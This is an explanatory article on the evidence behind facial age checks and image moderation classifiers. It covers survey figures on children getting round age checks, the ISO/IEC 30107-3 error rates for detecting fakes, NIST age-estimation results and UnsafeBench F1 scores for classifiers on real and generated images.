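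Children in the focus groups reported that little stopped them from trying again after a check had correctly found them too young. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 40% of the time. Attempts by the same person aren't independent, so finding the real figure requires a test that allows each person as many attempts as the service does and counts how many people get in.

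### Belief, use and measured success

Internet Matters found that 46% of children think age checks are easy to bypass and that 32% have bypassed one. News reports often put these figures next to the moustache story, but neither is a failure rate for facial age checks, because the first measures opinion and the second covers every method.

The survey questioned 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 in September and October 2025, and the 32% refers to the previous two months. The most common method was a false date of birth (13%), followed by someone else's login (9%) and someone else's device (8%). Only 3%, or about 38 children, reported using a random photograph to pass a facial age check. The survey has no figure for drawn facial hair. According to AVPA, Internet Matters confirmed that reports of drawn facial hair came only from the focus groups.

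BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a larger survey for the British government, found similar results among 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026. Of these, 39% said they had got round an age check, and another 14% had tried and failed. About a quarter of all the children had got round one by pretending to be someone older, and 6% of that group, or about 1.4% of all the children, mentioned altered images or disguises. Of the children who had encountered facial age estimation, 73% considered it effective, compared with 50% for entering a date of birth.

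PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks* describes other Ofcom research in which only 5% of children said they had bypassed age gates. Differences in age range, the period covered and what counts as a bypass could contribute to the gap between 5% and 39%. Children may also hide that they bypassed a check, or falsely claim that they did.

None of these surveys measured success rates. Calculating one requires the number of attempts and each person's true age, and services normally don't know people's true ages. The 32 services that Ofcom studied completed over 69 million checks between July and December 2025. On average, they judged 57.8% of users to be over 18 or over their challenge age, but this doesn't show how many of those decisions were right.

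The closest thing to a measurement comes from tracking people's online activity. In December 2025, about one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds spent time on dating services that had age checks and were meant to exclude them. They may have got in through an old account or a borrowed login rather than an error in the facial age estimate.

### Prints, masks, screens and game characters

The evidence about video-game characters is weaker than the evidence about moustaches. An 11-year-old girl in one of Internet Matters' focus groups described seeing online clips of people using footage of a game character turning its head to pass age checks. Her account is secondhand and doesn't identify which service accepted the footage or whether that service used liveness detection. Such footage is still a good test case because it imitates the head movement that some liveness checks require.

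The international standard for such tests is ISO/IEC 30107-3. It covers attacks in which somebody presents a fake to the camera, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a video on a screen, and it defines two error rates:

APCER for one kind of fake = presentations of that fake accepted as genuine / all presentations of that fake

BPCER = genuine presentations rejected as fake / all genuine presentations

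APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER for bona fide presentation classification error rate. Both rates are needed, because a detector that rejects everyone has an APCER of zero but a BPCER of 100%. They measure only the detection of fakes, so a genuine adult whom the age model mistakes for a child doesn't count towards BPCER.

The standard requires a separate APCER for each kind of fake because an attacker can choose the kind that works best. Pooling the kinds would hide a high error rate on one of them, as it does with AUROC. If a detector rejects all of 300 printed photographs but accepts 12 of 20 silicone masks, the pooled error rate is 3.75%, while the rate for masks is 60%.

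Presenting the same mask repeatedly adds little evidence, as with the 400 identical black images, so a report should state how many different fakes the laboratory made and how often it presented them.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test and report, but it sets no pass mark. A claim that a product "meets" the standard therefore means little without the kinds of fake tested, the number of presentations and the error rates. The standard also does not cover video that software feeds into the system in place of the camera's picture. Game footage could reach a check either way, and a good result on fakes shown to the camera is not evidence of how the system handles video fed in by software.

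### NIST's tests of age estimation

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs a continuing public test of age-estimation algorithms, which developers submit voluntarily. In 2014, the best algorithm had an average error of 4.3 years and came within five years of the true age for 67% of people. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results of the current series, for six algorithms. Their performance varied widely, and all had room for improvement.

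Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* covers a later edition, dated 15 May, in which average errors and differences between demographic groups were falling among the newest algorithms. In the Challenge 25 test, which sets the threshold at 25, Dermalog's algorithm had the lowest rate of wrong acceptances, letting through 1.7% of under-age people, plus or minus 1 percentage point.

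This figure can't be compared directly with the 12.1% of undisguised children whom Sarridis and colleagues' models accepted, because the age thresholds differ. A model has to overestimate by at least seven years to take anyone under 18 for 25, but only by one year to take a 12-year-old for 13. This difference could account for much of the gap.

NIST's age results also don't show how well a product detects fakes. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) lists age estimation and presentation attack detection as separate benchmarks, and a buyer needs both results for the same product. Even a low average error and a low APCER for masks don't show whether drawn stubble can fool the age model. That requires a third test, of the age model on live people with altered faces.

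### Moderation classifiers on generated images

People disagree about the right answers in image moderation, a difficulty that age checks don't have because a person has only one age. For example, whether an oil painting of a nude is unsafe depends on the policy. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's rules for its image generator DALL·E, which list 11 categories of unsafe content, including sexual, violent and hateful images.

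The researchers used 158 keywords to search for images in LAION-5B, an index of pictures from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of generated pictures. Two of them labelled each image, and a third settled disagreements. The labellers' agreement was only moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so some of the classifiers' apparent errors may be reasonable differences of judgement.

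UnsafeBench contains 10,146 images, of which 4,048 are unsafe. It excludes images that its annotators couldn't label as safe or unsafe, which made up 28.5% of the generated pictures but only 13.0% of the web pictures. The excluded images included blurry pictures and unreadable text, so UnsafeBench doesn't test how a moderation system handles pictures that people can't interpret. A deployed system still has to accept or reject such pictures, and a tester should score them separately.

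The main measure was the F1 score, which counts both kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × unsafe images flagged / (2 × unsafe images flagged + safe images flagged + unsafe images missed)

Qu and colleagues tested five dedicated classifiers and three general vision-language models. The table gives F1 scores for sexual content, a category that seven of the eight cover.

| Classifier | Real images | Generated images |
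|---|---|---|
| SD_Filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |

Five of the seven models did worse on generated images than on real ones, and the other two did better. Qu and colleagues attribute much of this to training data. NSFW_Detector and NudeNet were trained on real images and did worse on generated ones, while MultiHeaded was trained only on generated images and did better on them. This fits the results for the dedicated classifiers but doesn't obviously explain why LLaVA, a general-purpose model, did so much better on generated images.

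The F1 score also depends on how many of the images are unsafe. In UnsafeBench, 36% of the real images and 44% of the generated ones are unsafe, so a program that flagged every image would score 0.53 on the real images and 0.61 on the generated ones. Over all 11 categories, InstructBLIP scored 0.520 and 0.589, which is no better than that program if its scores cover all the images. GPT-4V did clearly better, scoring 0.712 and 0.707.

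Choosing a classifier by a single score can also be a mistake when missing an unsafe image is worse than flagging a safe one. For hateful images, the dedicated classifier Q16 had an F1 score of 0.533, compared with 0.423 for GPT-4V. But Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful images, while GPT-4V missed 14.4%. GPT-4V scored lower because it also flagged 42.5% of the safe images, compared with 16.6% for Q16. A platform that has people review flagged images might reasonably prefer GPT-4V.

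The real and generated images came from the same keywords but showed different scenes, so differences in content could explain part of the gap. To test this, Qu and colleagues altered real images that the classifiers had flagged correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to give each one an oil-painting style at six strengths, and also rearranged it into grids of three sizes, a layout common among generated pictures. After they discarded sets in which the content had changed, 17 originals and 153 variations remained. The share that NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16 flagged correctly generally fell as the style became stronger or the grid finer.

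This is better evidence than the comparison of two collections, because the content stays the same. But the classifiers had classified all the originals correctly, so their accuracy could only stay the same or fall. Applying the same alterations to safe images would show whether the classifiers stop recognising unsafe content in particular or become less reliable on paintings and grids in general.

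Qu and colleagues also trained their own classifier, PerspectiveVision, by fine-tuning LLaVA on their labelled images, many of which were generated. They report that it was the most effective classifier on five outside collections. This is a stronger test than using images from the same two websites, but the comparison dates from 2024, when GPT-4V was a leading model. Anyone who relies on a moderation classifier now should repeat the paired test with pictures from current generators, including at least one whose images were not used in training.
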